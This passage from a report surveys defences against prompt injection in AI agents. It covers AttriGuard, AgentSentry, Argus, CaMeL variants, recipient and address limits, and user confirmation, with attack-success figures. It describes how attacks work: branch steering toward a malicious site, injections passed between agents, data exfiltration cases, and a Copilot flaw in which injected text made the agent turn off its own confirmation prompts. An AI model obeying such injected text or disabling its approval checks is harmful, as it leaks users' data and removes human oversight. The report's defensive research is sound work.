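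*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack called *branch steering*. The paper adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for the different things the agent might find. An attacker can't add a branch but can deceive the model that reads the screen into taking the wrong one, for example one that leads to a malicious website.

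Protection can also fail when one agent passes a message to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines injections that spread this way. If the first agent's output reaches the second as an ordinary request, the second may treat it as trusted. Each message would therefore have to carry its trust labels.

### Testing what caused a tool call

AttriGuard, the defence He and colleagues built, lets the agent read everything and then tests each tool call before it runs. The question is whether the agent would still make the call if the retrieved text could inform it but not direct it. He and colleagues define the *control effect* of the retrieved text on a call $c$ as

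$$\text{CE}(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original text, and $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability after reading a version with no power to steer it. If an email raises the chance of a forwarding call from 0.6% to 60%, the control effect is $\log 100$, or about 4.6, and the email is clearly responsible.

Commercial models don't expose these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison by running the agent's latest step twice. For the second run, another language model rewrites the retrieved text. It turns structured data into prose and commands into descriptions of commands, so "you should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says to send the report. A stronger setting also weakens the reasons the text gives for acting. The second run repeats the agent's earlier actions exactly, so any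 difference comes from the rewriting.

If the second run doesn't call the same tool, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the call still fits the user's request. The agent still works from the original text, because an agent that acted only on rewritten text completed fewer tasks.

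AttriGuard stopped all four standard attacks on every model tested and usually had little effect on ordinary tasks. With AttriGuard, the Gemini agent completed 62 of 92 tasks, nine more than without it. The difference may be due to chance or to an instruction AttriGuard adds about grouping tool calls. Tasks took about three times as long with AttriGuard.

AttriGuard offers no guarantee, since an attacker can look for text that survives its rewriting. He et al. gave an automated attacker full knowledge of each defence and 200 tries at each of 61 cases. With Gemini as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 4 cases against AttriGuard, 18 against the detector PromptArmor and 50 against MELON, which, like AttriGuard, runs the agent twice. With Llama as the agent, the attacker succeeded in 6 cases against AttriGuard.

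*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test but also cleans the suspicious text so that the agent can revise its action and continue. No attack succeeded in the paper's main AgentDojo tests, and the false-alarm rate was 2% to 5%.

Encoding could matter more to these defences than to FIDES, because they rely on a language model to rewrite the attacker's text properly. The standard attacks use readable English, so they don't test this. AttriGuard also doesn't cover false text in an answer or requests to carry out whatever a file says, and FIDES doesn't solve these problems either.

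### Controls in the operating system

An agent that runs commands on a computer can do harm in more ways than you could predict from a list of tools. But whatever the model writes, any program it starts must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file or contact a server. Argus, which Kashyap and colleagues published in November 2026, checks those requests on Linux.

Argus first records the user's task, accepting only text that the user entered. It derives permissions from the task, such as reading one named file or changing the files in one folder. An administrator can add sites that many tasks need, such as a software library. Argus then holds any operation that could send data out or change files elsewhere while it looks for a matching permission. If it finds none, a separate language model decides whether the operation fits the task.

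Argus also tracks sensitive data between programs. If one command reads a password file and another tries to upload a copy, Argus links the two commands. When it blocks an action, it stops only the offending program, so the agent can find another way to finish the task.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks, running each five times and counting it as successful if it worked at least once. Argus lowered the attack success rate from 97% to 39% for GPT-5.1, from 56% to 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 57% to 37% for GLM-5.2 and from 8% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. It did best when an attack involved an unusual program or connection, and worse when the harmful steps were ordinary file reads and web requests, because in those cases it relied on the language model's judgement.

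Argus took about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, and task completion fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. It raised no false alarms with GPT-5.1 or Opus 4.7, but it raised them in 28% of ordinary runs with GLM-5.2.

CaMeL had a perfect score on AgentDojo, but with GPT-5.1 it stopped only 55% of the attacks in this test, slightly fewer than Argus. One possible reason is that a command line is a single tool that can do almost anything, so rules about which tools may run prevent less. The test also included attacks in the user's request, which CaMeL treats as trustworthy.

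Argus would probably help a mail assistant less, because at the kernel level, forwarding an email to an attacker and forwarding it to a colleague can both appear as a connection to the same mail server.

The table puts the designs side by side, but only the three rows from He and colleagues are directly comparable.

| Design and test | Attacks that succeeded, without and with it | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with it | Reported cost |
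|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting (He and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 16.9% → 18.3% | 58% → 57% | 13 seconds per task instead of 11 |
| CaMeL (same test) | 16.9% → 0% | 58% → 38% | 165 seconds per task |
| AttriGuard (same test) | 16.9% → 0% | 58% → 67% | 32 seconds per task |
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o) | 152 → 0 attacks | 84% → 50% | – |
| Argus (Kashyap and colleagues, GPT-5.1) | 97% → 39% | 98% → 98% | 21 milliseconds to attach, on average |

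### Fewer tools, recipients and web addresses

Simpler restrictions can prevent a lot without a second model or a system of labels. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes several in a product that connects AI assistants to a mailbox. In the product's middle setting, the assistant can file, label and draft messages, but the software doesn't give it any of the five tools that send mail, so an injection can't make the assistant use them.

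When the assistant can send mail, Considus limits the recipients by where it first found each address. The assistant may write to an address from a message's header, such as the sender's or that of someone copied in, but not to one that appeared only in a message's body or an attachment, unless the user adds it to a settings file that the assistant can't change. This is a small version of what CaMeL and FIDES do, because the decision depends on where a value came from.

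The rule would have blocked the October address if it appeared only in the hidden text. But anyone who emails the user appears in a header, so the rule wouldn't stop the assistant from sending private mail to an attacker who had emailed the user. A list of approved recipients is stricter but takes more work to maintain. Considus describes how its product works but gives no test results.

Web addresses need similar limits. Meta suggests that an agent open only addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed. This rule would have stopped ShadowLeak, where the agent built the address. The rule also has to cover images and links in the agent's answers. A list of permitted domains is weaker protection, because a permitted service may pass the data on, as Teams did in EchoLeak.

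### Asking the user to confirm

Meta, CaMeL and Prudentia all ask the user to decide cases that a rule can't. A confirmation works only if the software asks for it before the action, the agent can't answer for the user, and the user notices what is wrong.

Software often fails the first two conditions. Considus' tools won't send a message unless the assistant sets a value to indicate that the user has confirmed it, but a misled assistant could set the value itself. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall". Kashyap and colleagues describe a worse flaw in GitHub Copilot from 2025, in which instructions in a file or an issue could make the agent change its own settings so that it no longer asked before running commands. The agent therefore must not be able to control the part of the software that asks the user for confirmation.

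The evidence on how well people judge these requests is weak, given how much defences rely on their judgement. Kolluri and colleagues warn of *confirmation fatigue*, in which people who receive frequent requests start approving them without thinking, but the studies they cite are from 2011 and 2016, before AI agents of this kind existed. Their own experiments had no human participants. They assumed that a person would approve the legitimate actions and stop the malicious ones, and their result of no successful attacks depends on that assumption.

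In WASP's GitLab tasks, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action needed about three approvals per task, just to post a comment or upvote a post. Someone who gave it twenty such tasks a day would answer about sixty requests, nearly all of them harmless.

Prudentia reduces the number of interruptions by sometimes asking the user to *endorse* text instead of approving each action. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted and does all ten. This saves nine interruptions, but it makes hidden text useful to an attacker again. The user would endorse the words on the screen, but the agent would also receive any hidden words, now labelled as trusted. To prevent this, the software would need to show or remove the hidden text before asking for endorsement.

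A request to approve a specific action doesn't have this problem, because by then the model has turned the hidden text into a visible recipient and message. In the October fraud, the controller would have seen a request to forward an invoice to an address beginning with "ap.confirm" at the controller's own company, which might well have seemed fine. A better request would also show that the address came from an unknown sender's email. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing this kind of information but leave the design of such requests to future work.

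Some developers are asking users for approval less often. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. For email, a draft may be a better compromise than an automatic check or a request for approval. The agent writes the message, and the user must open it and press send before it goes out.
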